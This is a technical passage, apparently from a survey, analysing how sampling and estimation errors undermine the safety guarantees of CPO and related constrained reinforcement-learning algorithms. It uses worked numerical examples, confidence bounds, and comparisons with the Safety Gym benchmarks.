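When the policy is over the limit, shortening the step usually leaves a larger predicted violation. If the estimated violation ĉ is 1 and the recomputed forecast reduction is only 0.9, a shorter step will typically reduce cost even less. A check that required the forecast to meet the limit could therefore reject every step length. OmniSafe's condition avoids this by requiring only that the forecast cost not rise, but it would also accept a step that removes only 1 percent of the violation.

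An error in ĉ escapes the search completely because the same ĉ enters the forecast for every candidate. If the true gap is 2, ĉ is −1 and the proposed step raises cost by 0.7, the forecasts are:

| Fraction of the step | Forecast gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | −0.65 | 2.35 |
| 0 | −1 | 2 |

The cost forecast is too low by 3 at every step length, including zero, and each candidate appears to satisfy the constraint. Only new trajectories can reveal the error. Even errors in the forecast change in cost are hard to detect, because the search reuses the batch that produced the step, and a step chosen using noisy estimates tends to look better on those estimates than it really is.

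The mismatch of scales in OmniSafe's code weakens the cost check further. With γ = 0.995 and ĉ = −1, the code accepts a forecast rise of up to 1 in average cost per time step, which corresponds to a rise of 200 in the discounted cost return. The check would rarely reject a step when the policy appears to be below the limit.

*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023), which limits the highest cost in any single state instead of the total cost, also adopts CPO's recovery step and line search. It justifies both by approximation error, which can leave the problem with no solution and can cause either type of step to violate the constraints. The line search can correct these violations only as far as they show up in the sampled batch.

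### Other thresholds for recovery

C-TRPO, the method that builds the cost limit into the trust region, takes a recovery step whenever the estimated cost return exceeds the limit. Milosevic and colleagues need this rule because their modified divergence is defined only for policies below the limit. After a violation, C-TRPO resumes optimizing reward only once the cost has fallen to a set fraction of the limit, a form of hysteresis.

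One experiment tested C-TRPO's sensitivity to noise by adding random errors to its cost value estimates on a task where a simulated ant must run without exceeding a speed limit. Total violations over training increased with the amount of noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 also slightly lowered the final reward. The added errors can affect both the choice between a feasible step and a recovery step and the direction of each step, so the test does not show how much of the harm came from wrong choices.

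Constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO; Xu, Liang and Lan, 2021) uses a simpler update, with a tolerance η for how far the estimated cost may exceed the limit. If ĉ is at most η, CRPO takes a step to increase reward, with no cost constraint. Otherwise, it takes a step only to reduce cost. With several constraints, it picks any one whose estimated violation exceeds η and reduces that cost. The steps can come from any standard policy optimizer, including TRPO.

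The table compares how often each rule triggers a step that only lowers cost, with SE = 1 and m = 1.41. It leaves out C-TRPO's hysteresis and sets η to 0.5.

| True gap | CPO: ĉ > 1.41 | CRPO: ĉ > 0.5 | C-TRPO: ĉ > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1% | 7% | 16% |
| 0 | 8% | 31% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 50% | 69% |
| 1 | 34% | 69% | 84% |
| 2 | 72% | 93% | 98% |

At a gap of 2, CRPO misses a recovery in 7 percent of batches and CPO in 28 percent. But a miss is more harmful in CRPO because its reward step ignores cost. In the earlier example, where a pure reward step raises cost by 0.71, the gap after a miss is 2.7 for CRPO and averages 1.2 for CPO. Averaged over all batches, the gap after the update is almost the same, at about 0.73 for CRPO and 0.76 for CPO. Judging safety therefore requires both the frequency of wrong choices and the effect of each step.

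C-TRPO rarely misses a large violation, but a policy exactly at the limit has a 50% chance of triggering a recovery step. A policy that stays at the limit, where reward is often highest, therefore loses many reward-improving updates to recovery. The modified trust region reduces this problem by steering the policy away from the limit, although it calculates the distance to the limit from the same noisy cost estimate.

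Tangri and Calliess constrain the probability of a high-cost trajectory, which requires an additional test. Their method first checks whether a step inside the trust region can bring the average cost within the limit. If none can, it lowers the average as much as possible. If a step can meet the limit on the average but not the constraint on the probability bound, the method improves that bound while keeping the average within the limit. It optimizes reward only if a step can satisfy both constraints. It checks the average first because the bound requires the average to be within the limit.

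The first check is the same as CPO's comparison of c with m, so it has the same error probabilities. The second also depends on the estimated variance of the cost, so the method has another check whose result noise can change. However, Tangri and Calliess point out that because the bound is conservative, a policy that satisfies it only because of estimation error may still satisfy the original constraint. They also say that their guarantees, like CPO's, do not account for errors in the estimated costs and advantages.

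### CRPO's guarantee with estimated costs

Xu and colleagues' guarantee for CRPO includes estimation error. At each iteration, the algorithm trains a critic to predict the cost of every action in every state, then estimates the cost return by averaging the predictions over starting states and the policy's actions there. If the critic is 1 too low in every state, CRPO's ĉ is also 1 too low, which could prevent a needed cost step. The same error would be harmless in CPO.

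The analysis accounts for this by bounding the critic's error. In tasks with finitely many states and actions, where the critic stores a separate value for each state-action pair, its estimates converge to the correct costs. With enough training at every iteration, all the estimates are accurate with high probability. Every policy that passes the test then has a true cost of at most d + η plus a small estimation error.

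CRPO keeps a list of the policies that pass the cost check and returns one of them at random, so the proof also has to show that the list contains enough good policies. The tolerance η helps because the best policy that satisfies the constraint has a cost of at most d. Whenever CRPO takes a cost step, the current policy's cost is therefore at least η higher than the best policy's, apart from estimation error. Each cost step makes a minimum amount of progress toward the best policy, which limits how many such steps the algorithm can take. Xu and colleagues show that either the list is long or its policies are on average at least as good as the best policy that satisfies the constraint.

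After T iterations, with |S| states and |A| actions, the average reward shortfall and the average violation of the returned policy are both at most of order

    √(|S||A|) / ((1 − γ)^1.5 × √T)

and η is of the same order. Halving the bound takes four times as many iterations. Each iteration also needs at least about four times as much critic training, because the required amount grows at least in proportion to T. The total amount of training therefore rises by a factor of about 16.

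The bound is very loose at CPO's discount factor. For a small task with 25 states and four actions, the expression is about 28,000/√T at γ = 0.995. Bringing it down to 1 would take 800 million iterations, up to a constant factor. The result establishes how fast the violation shrinks, but a user cannot rely on it to set the tolerance for a practical run.

For neural networks with one hidden layer, a second theorem adds an error inversely proportional to the eighth root of the network's width, so halving that error takes a network 256 times as wide. As printed, the theorem's tolerance also includes a term proportional to the width divided by √T, but its bound on the violation does not. An accepted policy can exceed the limit by the full tolerance, so the argument that Xu and colleagues outline seems to require that term in the bound too. A wider network would then need many more iterations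 for the same guarantee.

Both theorems cover the policy that CRPO returns at the end but do not limit how much each policy it runs during training violates the constraints. CPO's near-satisfaction guarantee applies to individual updates but assumes exact expectations. None of these guarantees limits how unsafe a robot's behavior could become at a particular update when costs are only estimated.

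Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm, each with two cost constraints. They used TRPO for the steps, set the tolerance η to 0.5 and averaged the results over 10 random seeds. Costs fell below the limits faster than with a primal-dual method and then stayed close to them. Performance changed little over a wide range of tolerances. They did not test CPO, so the experiments do not show whether switching between two simple steps works better than CPO's three-way test.

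### Making recovery less costly

An algorithm can also protect reward during the recovery step, which limits the harm if the apparent violation is only a sampling error. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) looks for the direction that lowers cost most without lowering reward. If no such direction leads back to the set of policies within the limit, it chooses a policy in that set that loses as little reward as possible. When the violation is real, preserving reward can slow the reduction in cost, because it rules out CPO's recovery direction whenever that direction lowers reward.

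First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS), a later method based on CPO, has no separate recovery step. According to OmniSafe's *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, CPO has three sources of error: sampling, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the conjugate gradient method. FOCOPS is said there to avoid the last two. Sampling error remains, so FOCOPS can still react to a violation that exists only in the batch, even though it has no threshold that triggers a recovery step.

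*A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) addresses sampling error more directly. When a policy leaves the safe set, the algorithm returns to an earlier policy, collects more samples there and takes a smaller step. The larger sample reduces the error in the new estimates, whereas CPO computes its recovery step from the same batch that indicated a violation. But the algorithm still has to detect the violation from samples, and restarting from the earlier policy is safe only if that policy's cost estimate was accurate.

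## What sampling error does to the near-satisfaction guarantee

CPO's near-satisfaction guarantee limits the cost return after one update, provided the algorithm knows every average exactly. Achiam and colleagues state it as their Proposition 2:

    J_C(π_next) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

    ε = largest value of | E[ A_C(s, a) ] | in any state s,   actions from π_next

The cost advantages are those of the current policy, so in each state the expectation measures how much the expected future cost changes if the new policy picks one action and the current policy picks all the later ones. At the delivery robot's corner, the expected future cost is 7 for the doorway and 1 for the quiet street, and the current policy picks each half the time. A new policy that picks the doorway 57 percent of the time has an expected cost advantage of 0.07 × 6 = 0.42 there, so ε is at least 0.42.

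### The proof in outline

With exact averages, the forecast of the next policy's cost is wrong only because it uses the current policy's states. The new policy's expected advantage is at most ε in any state, so this error is at most ε/(1 − γ) times the total change in state frequencies.

That change is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average total variation distance between the two policies. (The total variation distance in a state is half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities.) Pinsker's inequality then connects this distance to the trust region. It states that the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so the average distance is at most √(δ/2). Multiplying the three parts gives

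    ε/(1 − γ) × 2γ/(1 − γ) × √(δ/2) = √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

The update keeps the forecast itself at or below d, which completes the proof.

This last part of the argument fails for recovery steps, because CPO takes them only when no permitted step brings the forecast down to d. If the cost return is 20, the limit d is 10 and a permitted step can change the forecast by at most 1.41, the same argument shows only that the next cost return is at most 18.59 plus the extra term.

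### A loose bound even with perfect data

At γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, the extra term is about 5,600ε, or about 2,400 for the robot's ε of 0.42. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a cost return above 200, so with a limit of 10, the bound is uninformative whenever ε exceeds 0.034.

A smaller trust region helps, but it would have to be tiny. If ε shrinks in proportion to the step length, the extra term is proportional to δ, and reducing it from 2,400 to 1 would require steps about 49 times shorter. But ε may not shrink this way, because the radius limits the average KL divergence while ε depends on the worst state. If railroad crossings make up one in 1,000 of the states the robot visits, a drastic change in behavior at crossings, with a KL divergence of 5, uses only half of the radius.

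In practice, CPO's cost stays much closer to the limit than this bound guarantees. Achiam and colleagues show that the extra term would disappear if the forecast used the new policy's value function instead of the current policy's, but evaluating every candidate this way would take too much computation. The proposition is useful mainly for showing how the error depends on δ and γ.

The later bounds have the same form. For the average cost, Tangri and Calliess prove CPO's bound with a separate discount factor for costs. They note that the bound loosens as that factor approaches 1, unless the trust region shrinks to match. For C-TRPO, Milosevic and colleagues replace δ with what remains of the radius after subtracting the term that keeps steps away from the limit. If that term uses three-quarters of the radius, the bound's extra term halves. Both groups say their analyses leave out finite-sample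 error.

### The bound with estimation errors

Adding the missing errors takes only a little algebra. Write J for the current policy's true cost return and L(π′) for the true forecast of the change in cost under a candidate π′. The algorithm has estimates of both, Ĵ and L̂(π′), and enforces Ĵ + L̂(π′) ≤ d. It also keeps the KL divergence measured on the batch at or below δ. The true forecast is

    J + L(π′) = [ Ĵ + L̂(π′) ] + [ J − Ĵ ] + [ L(π′) − L̂(π′) ]

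The first bracket is at most d. This gives

    J_C(π_next) ≤ d + e_J + e_L + √(2(δ + e_D)) × γε / (1 − γ)²

where e_J is the amount by which the batch underestimates the current cost return. The other two errors are maxima over every candidate that the algorithm could have chosen: e_L is the largest underestimate of a change in cost, and e_D is the largest underestimate of a KL divergence.

| Term | Effect of cutting δ to a quarter | Effect of four times as much data |
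|---|---|---|
| e_J | None | Halves |
| e_L | Halves | Sampling part halves, critic bias may remain |
| Extra term | Falls to a quarter, if ε shrinks with the step | Shrinks only through e_D |

The error in the KL divergence matters least. In the earlier calculation for CPO's humanoid, a step with an estimated divergence of δ had a true divergence of 1.49δ. This raises the extra term by 22 percent, from 5,600ε to about 6,900ε.

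Although the extra term dominates the formula, e_J and e_L probably matter more in practice. A value of 2,400 is a worst case that can't occur when the cost return is at most 200, while sampling errors occur in every batch. If σ is 10, the standard error from the humanoid's 50 trajectories is 1.4, compared with a limit of 10.

### Why the error bound must cover every candidate

For a policy chosen before the batch is collected, an unbiased cost forecast is as likely to be too high as too low. CPO instead uses the batch to choose its policy, favoring candidates that appear to meet the limit. Some of these appear to meet it only because the batch underestimates their cost.

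Suppose the delivery robot's cost return is known to be 9 and the limit is 10, so an update may add at most 1. The algorithm considers 20 candidate updates, all of which would earn more reward but add 2 to the cost return. The batch gives an unbiased estimate of each candidate's effect on the cost return, with independent normal errors and a standard error of 1. Each candidate has a 16 percent chance of appearing acceptable, but there is a 97 percent chance that at least one of the 20 will. The algorithm then picks a candidate that appears acceptable but violates the limit.

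| Number of candidates | Chance that at least one appears acceptable | Average error of the lowest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0 |
| 5 | 58% | −1.2 |
| 20 | 97% | −1.9 |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | −2.5 |

This is selection bias. Each forecast is correct on average, but the forecast of the chosen candidate is not.

A trust region contains infinitely many candidates, and their errors are related. In the linear model, the forecast error for a step x is (b̂ − b)ᵀx. Let a be the typical size of the estimated cost advantages, as in the calculation of how noise inflates s. Under the same assumptions, a step to the edge of the trust region that was fixed in advance has a typical forecast error of

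    √(2δ) × a / ((1 − γ)√N)

where N is the number of time steps. For the humanoid's batch of 50,000, this is about 0.13a. The largest error over all steps in the trust region is greater by a factor of √n, where n is the number of policy parameters. With 9,012 parameters, it is about 12a. If a is one-third, the typical error is 0.04 for a step fixed in advance, but e_L is about 4.

A recovery step incurs most of the largest possible error because it minimizes the predicted cost. In the earlier example, where noise raised the largest predicted cost change from 3 to 5, the step reduced cost by 3.2 less than predicted, which is 80 percent of the maximum error of 4. A feasible step usually incurs less error because it maximizes reward instead. But when steps that raise reward also raise cost, the constraint rules out many high-reward steps unless the batch underestimates their cost.

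CPO's line search can't remove the bias because it reuses the same batch. If the algorithm instead checked the chosen step on a second batch from the current policy, the check's typical error would again be about 0.13a, since the step would not depend on the errors in the new data.

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, face the same problem in tasks with finitely many states, where the algorithm estimates transition probabilities and plans with them. Without a cost limit, it can plan backward from the last step, so the values at one step do not depend on the transition estimates for earlier steps. With a limit on total cost, this independence no longer holds. The estimated total cost depends on the transition estimates at every step and determines which policies are allowed, so the chosen policy is correlated with all the estimation errors.

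They weight cost by a fixed multiplier and combine it with the reward, which gives an ordinary problem where planning backward works again. They round the multiplier to a finite grid of values and apply a union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities of all the cases it covers. For M cases, the resulting error grows only as √(log M), so a grid of multipliers adds little error. But the number of cases needed to cover a neural network's trust region grows exponentially with n, so the error is again proportional to √n.

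### A probability statement

The errors are random, so a guarantee that includes them can hold only with some probability. Suppose e_J, e_L and e_D each have a limit that they exceed with probability at most p/3. Then, by the union bound, the inequality in the previous section holds with probability at least 1 − p when these limits replace the errors. The errors do not have to be independent, which matters because they come from the same batch.

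For e_J, Hoeffding's inequality needs no assumption about the shape of the cost distribution, only its range. If N independent trajectories each have a discounted cost between 0 and B, then

    P( |Ĵ − J| > t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nt² / B²)

With γ = 0.995, trajectories of 1,000 steps and a cost of at most 1 per step, B is 199. For 50 trajectories and 95 percent confidence, solving for t gives

    t = 199 × √( ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 50) ) ≈ 38

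The error bound t exceeds the cost limit of 10, so even a batch with no cost would not show that the policy meets the limit. If only underestimates matter, t falls to 34. Reducing the two-sided bound to 1 would take about 73,000 trajectories, or 73 million time steps, for a single update.

Hoeffding's inequality is so loose here because it allows for a policy that spends half of its trajectories at a cost of 0 and half at 199. Most policies vary far less, and variance-based bounds take advantage of this. The empirical Bernstein inequality uses the standard deviation σ̂ calculated from the batch. With probability at least 1 − p,

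    J ≤ Ĵ + σ̂ √( 2 ln(2/p) / N ) + 7B ln(2/p) / (3(N − 1))

The middle term is proportional to the standard error. The last term allows for rare, high-cost trajectories that may be absent from the batch. It falls faster than the middle term as N grows but is large for small batches. The table compares one-sided 95 percent confidence limits on the error for σ̂ = 10 and B = 199.

| Trajectories | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Normal approximation |
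|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34 | 39 | 2.3 |
| 500 | 11 | 4.6 | 0.7 |
| 5,000 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

At 50 trajectories, the variance-based bound is 39 units, which is worse than Hoeffding's, and 35 of those units come from the last term. If σ were known to be 10, the ordinary Bernstein inequality would give a bound of 7.4, but σ changes with the policy and the algorithm has to estimate it.

The normal approximation gives much smaller error margins because it ignores trajectories the sample may have missed. This is a serious omission for the delivery robot that occasionally gets stuck in a crowd. If it never gets stuck in a batch of 50 trips, Ĵ and σ̂ are both 0, and the normal approximation puts the cost return at exactly 0, when the true value is 15. The empirical Bernstein limit is 176, which is valid but too loose to be useful.

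The extra term depends on ε, which is a maximum over all states, including states that the batch never visited. Inequalities for averages don't apply to such a maximum, and the algorithm can't estimate it reliably, so it can only assume a worst case.

### Covering many updates

A training run of 10 million steps with batches of 50,000 contains 200 updates. If each update's bound held independently with 95 percent probability, the chance that all 200 held would be about 0.004 percent. To guarantee 95 percent confidence over the whole run by the union bound, each update can have a failure probability of at most 0.05/200 = 0.00025.

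The union bound increases the error limit only moderately because the limit depends on the square root of a logarithm. For 50 trajectories, the one-sided Hoeffding limit rises from 34 to 57. The normal approximation's limit roughly doubles, from 2.3 to 4.9, but the approximation is least reliable for such improbable errors. The union bound is valid even though each policy depends on earlier batches, because the algorithm fixes each policy before collecting new trajectories.

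A user who does not know the number of updates in advance can give update k a failure probability proportional to 1/k², so that the probabilities have a finite sum however long training lasts. The Hoeffding limit at update 200 would then be 75.

### A bound that includes sampling error

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) account for sampling error in CPO's guarantee. In their setting, a failure such as a robot falling over ends the episode, and the constraint caps the probability of failure at χ. They train a critic to overestimate the danger of the current policy's actions. Before acting, the agent samples actions from its policy until the critic's estimate for one of them is low enough. If none of 100 sampled actions qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

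With high probability, their Theorem 1 gives

    P(failure under π_next) ≤ χ + e_J − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

Here e_J is the sampling error in the failure rate, and Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the cost advantages. There is no selection term like e_L, because the theorem takes the overestimate as given. A large enough Δ would cancel the other errors and keep the failure probability below χ.

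At CPO's settings, however, no critic could overestimate by enough to meet the condition. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the worst case, ε = 2, so Δ must exceed 2√(2δ)γ/(1 − γ), or about 56. The critic predicts probabilities, so it can overestimate an advantage by at most 2. To meet the condition, δ would have to be about 800 times smaller.

The theorem as printed also makes e_J fall as 1/N, but the correct rate for an average is 1/√N. In the experiments, χ is 0.03. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1,660 episodes to bound the one-sided error in the failure rate by that amount at 95 percent confidence.

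The proof also assumes that every action passes the critic's test, but the fallback action used after 100 attempts may not. The test's threshold is (1 − γ) times χ minus the measured failure rate, with the subtraction done first, so it becomes negative once that rate exceeds χ. No predicted probability can then pass the test, and the agent relies entirely on the fallback.

In experiments on simulated navigation, object pushing and walking, the method had up to 50 percent fewer failures than earlier safe exploration methods. CPO also reached a failure rate near zero, but later in training. Failures still occurred with χ set to 0. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute them mainly to the critic's errors early in training, which they say the theory cannot account for precisely.

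*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) avoids the extra term by controlling actions instead of limiting the size of updates. The agent has a budget for future cost. When the policy's proposed actions would exceed the budget on average, a shield mixes in the action that a backup critic predicts to be the safest. The resulting bound on expected cost holds throughout training and depends only on that critic's accuracy. The bound doesn't contain ε or δ, but the critic's largest error over all states and actions is as hard to measure from a batch as ε.

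### How accuracy has to change with the radius

Research on general optimization shows how to balance sampling error and step length. The algorithm in *Stochastic Optimization Using a Trust-Region Method and Random Models* (2015) builds a random model of the objective and minimizes it within a radius r. It then estimates the objective at the old and new points, accepts the step if the improvement is large enough, and adjusts r accordingly.

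For such methods to converge, *Stochastic Trust Region Methods with Trust Region Radius Depending on Probabilistic Models* (2019) requires the error in the model's gradient to be at most a constant times the trust-region radius r, with a fixed probability. The required accuracy therefore rises as r shrinks, while the required probability stays the same, as *A stochastic first-order trust-region method with inexact restoration for finite-sum minimization* (2021) points out.

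A gradient error e changes the forecast by up to e × r, while the error from treating a curved function as linear is proportional to r². If e stays constant as r shrinks, the sampling error eventually exceeds the linearization error. The two stay in proportion only if e is proportional to r.

In CPO, r corresponds to √δ. Cutting δ to a quarter halves the step, so the cost gradient b must be twice as accurate, which takes four times as much data. By the same reasoning, the error in the cost gap c should be proportional to r², so it must fall to a quarter, which takes 16 times as many trajectories. CPO keeps the batch size fixed, so if a user shrinks the trust region for safety, nearly all the remaining error soon comes from sampling.

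Some of these conditions are stricter than necessary. *Trust-Region Sequential Quadratic Programming for Stochastic Optimization with Random Models* (2024) notes that earlier work required accurate models at every point in the trust region, and replaces this with a condition on the points the algorithm reaches. It also relaxes an earlier rule that tied expected errors in the objective to r³. But it assumes the constraints are known exactly, whereas CPO has to estimate its constraint. These methods also evaluate the new point before accepting it, which in reinforcement learning could mean running an unsafe policy.

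### How many samples strict satisfaction takes

Sample-complexity theory asks how much data any algorithm needs to find a good policy. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, compare two goals. Under relaxed feasibility, the final policy may fall short of the best reward by α and exceed the cost limit by α. Under strict feasibility, it may still lose α in reward but must not exceed the limit at all. The algorithm can query a simulator for the next state after any state and action. With |S| states and |A| actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of queries is

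    relaxed:   |S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ α²)
    strict:    |S||A| / ((1 − γ)⁵ α² ζ²)

Here ζ is the Slater constant, the distance between the cost limit and the cost return of the safest policy. The relaxed rate matches the best possible rate for problems with no cost limit. For the strict case, a proof shows that no algorithm can do substantially better on the hardest problems.

The strict version takes more data because the algorithm must target a cost below the limit by at least its estimation error. Lowering the cost by h can require using the safest policy a fraction h/ζ of the time. Each use can lose up to 1/(1 − γ) in reward, so the total loss can be h/(ζ(1 − γ)). Keeping this loss within α requires h to be at most αζ(1 − γ), so the error in the cost estimate can be no larger than that.

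Suppose γ is 0.995, the limit is 10 and the safest policy has zero cost, so ζ is 10. For α = 1, the strict goal requires estimating cost to within about 0.05, while the relaxed goal requires only 1. The strict goal therefore needs 20 times the accuracy and 400 times the data. With 25 states and four actions, the formulas give 800 million queries for the relaxed goal and 320 billion for the strict one. If the safest policy were only 1 below the limit, the strict goal would need 100 times as many queries as that.

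Liu and colleagues find the same separation between the two goals when the agent has no simulator and must learn from complete episodes. Their algorithm deliberately underestimates costs during learning to encourage exploration, and compensates with a tighter limit when the final policy must be strictly safe. The policies it runs during learning can still violate the limit. For tasks with long-run average rewards, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) tightens the estimated constraint by αζ/32 and also finds that the number of samples grows with 1/ζ². The relaxed bound in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) grows in proportion to the number of constraints.

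These results apply to small tasks with a separate estimate for every state and action. Mondal and Aggarwal's *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* covers policies with a limited number of parameters, including neural networks that meet certain conditions. Their primal-dual method needs about four times as many samples to halve the violation, compared with 64 times as many under the rate they list for CRPO. But the number of samples also grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁷, which is about 10¹⁶ at γ = 0.995. An error also remains if the network can't represent good enough policies.

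Their bound applies to the average violation over all the policies in a run, so a policy 5 over the limit and another 5 under it cancel out. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026), which covers agents that see only part of the state, bounds lost reward and constraint violation, but also only on average over iterations. These bounds grow in proportion to the estimation error, and they do not ensure that the policy is safe at any particular iteration or at the end of training.

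## How the errors add up over a training run

CPO collects a new batch before every update, so an error in one estimate of the cost return does not carry over into the next. The violations that these errors cause still add up over a run, which can contain hundreds of updates. Cost regret measures the total by summing the amount by which the cost return exceeds the limit at each update. Policies under the limit count as zero, so they don't offset the violations.

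### A policy held at the limit

Suppose every update exactly cancels the estimated cost gap. Write J_k for the true cost return of policy k and e_k for the error in its estimate. The estimated gap is J_k + e_k − d, so the next policy has a cost return of

    J_{k+1} = J_k − (J_k + e_k − d) = d − e_k

The next policy's true cost equals the limit minus the last estimation error. If a batch underestimates the cost by 2, the next policy ends up 2 over the limit. This assumes that maximizing reward pushes the policy's cost up to the limit and that the trust region is large enough for the policy to get there in one step.

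If the errors are symmetric, half of the policies violate the limit. If they are also normal, the average violation over all updates is SE/√(2π), or about 0.4 SE. For CPO's simulated humanoid, with 50 trajectories per batch and a σ of 10, the SE is 1.4, so 200 updates produce a cost regret of about 113.

Researchers can only calculate regret from measured costs, which contain errors. A policy that stayed exactly at the limit would have no true regret, but its measured regret would grow by 0.4 SE per update. Measured regret therefore exaggerates violations by algorithms that operate close to the limit.

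### Bias, step size and delay

If a persistent bias makes every forecast too low by B, the next cost return is d + B − e_k, and the average cost stays above the limit however long training lasts. The table compares the two kinds of error for an SE of 1.

| Errors | Average cost | Average violation per update | With four times as many trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | At the limit | 0.40 | 0.20 |
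| Bias of 1 only | 1 over | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both | 1 over | 1.08 | 1.00 |

An error in the length of the cost gradient changes how much of the gap each update removes. If each update removes a fraction α of the estimated gap, the typical size of the true gap settles at √(α/(2 − α)) times the SE. When the estimated gradient is twice as long as the true one, α is 0.5 and the typical gap is 0.58 SE, although large violations take several updates to correct. When the estimated gradient is two-thirds as long as the true one, α is 1.5, so each update overshoots and the typical gap rises to 1.73 SE.

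Delay in the cost estimate can make the cost oscillate even without sampling noise. OmniSafe's code averages costs over the last 50 episodes, which may come from three batches of 20. Suppose a policy's cost has been 4 over the limit for some time, and each update then lowers the true cost by the averaged gap. The true gap goes from 4 to 0, −2.4, −2.2, −0.4, 1.1 and 1.3. An oscillating cost curve therefore doesn't by itself show that sampling noise is responsible.

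### Alternating between reward and recovery

The simple model is inaccurate when the largest predicted cost change is small compared with the SE. The sign of the estimated gap then determines almost every update. Suppose reward steps raise the true cost by u and recovery steps lower it by r, both small compared with the SE. The cost settles at the level where a fraction u/(u + r) of updates are recovery steps, because the increases and decreases then balance.

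| Effect of a recovery step | Share of recovery steps | Where the cost settles |
|---|---|---|
| Three times that of a reward step | 25% | 0.67 SE below the limit |
| Equal | 50% | At the limit |
| One-third | 75% | 0.67 SE above the limit |

With an accurate cost gradient, a recovery step lowers cost as much as the trust region allows. In the linear model, this is at least as much as an ordinary update raises it, so the cost settles at or below the limit. Noise in the cost gradient weakens recovery steps and can make the cost settle above the limit. Random errors that average zero can therefore cause a persistent violation that looks like bias.

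Alternation can also cause a lasting loss of reward. Wagner and colleagues describe a task with a cost limit of zero in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a second state, where one action is safe and the other can incur a cost. The best policy goes to the second state and takes the safe action. Even with exact expectations, CPO never raises the probability of going there, because avoiding the state also reduces the cost. Wagner and colleagues also note that CRPO tends to oscillate between reward steps and cost steps.

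### What CPO's original experiments measured

Achiam and colleagues report that CPO's cost followed the limit almost exactly in the two point-robot tasks. Their primal-dual baseline usually ended within the limit but violated it during training. In Ant-Circle, the baseline's cost spiked around iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the multiplier lagged behind.

Except in Point-Gather, the published cost curves plot the modified cost that CPO constrained, not the true cost. The modified cost is the true cost plus a prediction of danger that is never negative, so a policy whose modified cost is at the limit has a true cost at or below the limit.

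The curves also average over five seeds in the point-robot tasks and ten in the others, which hides oscillation within single runs. In Point-Gather, the earlier Poisson calculation gave an SE of 5.5 percent of the limit. In the simple model, each run would violate the limit in half of its updates, by about 2 percent of the limit when averaged over all updates. The average cost of five runs would typically be within 2.5 percent of the limit, so even with this much noise, the averaged curve would follow the limit almost exactly.

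Achiam and colleagues also compared the true cost with and without the added prediction. Adding it almost completely compensated for CPO's approximation errors, and CPO nearly satisfied the constraint even without it. But the added prediction makes the constraint stricter, which reduces violations whatever their cause, so this comparison does not distinguish sampling noise from model error.

### Safety Gym and the approximation-error explanation

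*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) found much larger violations. Ray and colleagues introduced Safety Gym, in which a point robot, a car or a four-legged robot must reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the agent can't memorize a safe route. They compared CPO with two unconstrained algorithms, TRPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), and with versions of both that use a Lagrange multiplier for cost.

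| Algorithm | Reward | Violation by the final policy | Average cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The figures are relative to PPO and averaged over 18 environments with three seeds each. Ray and colleagues call CPO's poor performance surprising, and Achiam was the lead author of the original CPO paper.

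Noise in the estimated cost return is unlikely to explain this result by itself. In an environment where PPO exceeds the limit by 50, a violation of 0.59 means that CPO exceeds it by about 30. Under the simple model, an excess that large would require an SE of about 74. TRPO-Lagrangian also estimates its cost return from samples, yet it almost satisfied the constraint, so CPO's problem must involve how it uses the estimates. One important difference is that CPO computes its multiplier from a single batch, while the Lagrangian methods adjust theirs gradually.

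Ray and colleagues acknowledge that averaging cost over training can hide violations of the cost limit. A run whose cost alternates between 5 and 15 has the same average cost as one that stays at 10. With a limit of 10, the first run has a cost regret of 5 for every two updates and the second has none.

Later papers trace CPO's violations to approximation errors. *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (2021) credits Ray and colleagues with showing that these errors keep CPO from fully satisfying constraints in more complicated environments. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* gives the same explanation for the violations in its own tests. The term "approximation errors" is ambiguous because both a finite batch and a linear model produce them. Yang and colleagues found that CPO clearly violated the limit when controlling a simulated ant,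 and they specifically blame the linear and quadratic approximations, whose errors would remain even with unlimited data.

*Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that in its Safety Gym experiments, CPO sometimes failed to learn a safe policy on harder tasks, such as those with the car, because recovery steps did not lower the cost. A noisy cost gradient could cause this, as could a linear model that is inaccurate over the length of the step. These comparisons show that CPO violates the limit but do not isolate the cause.

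### The C-TRPO benchmark

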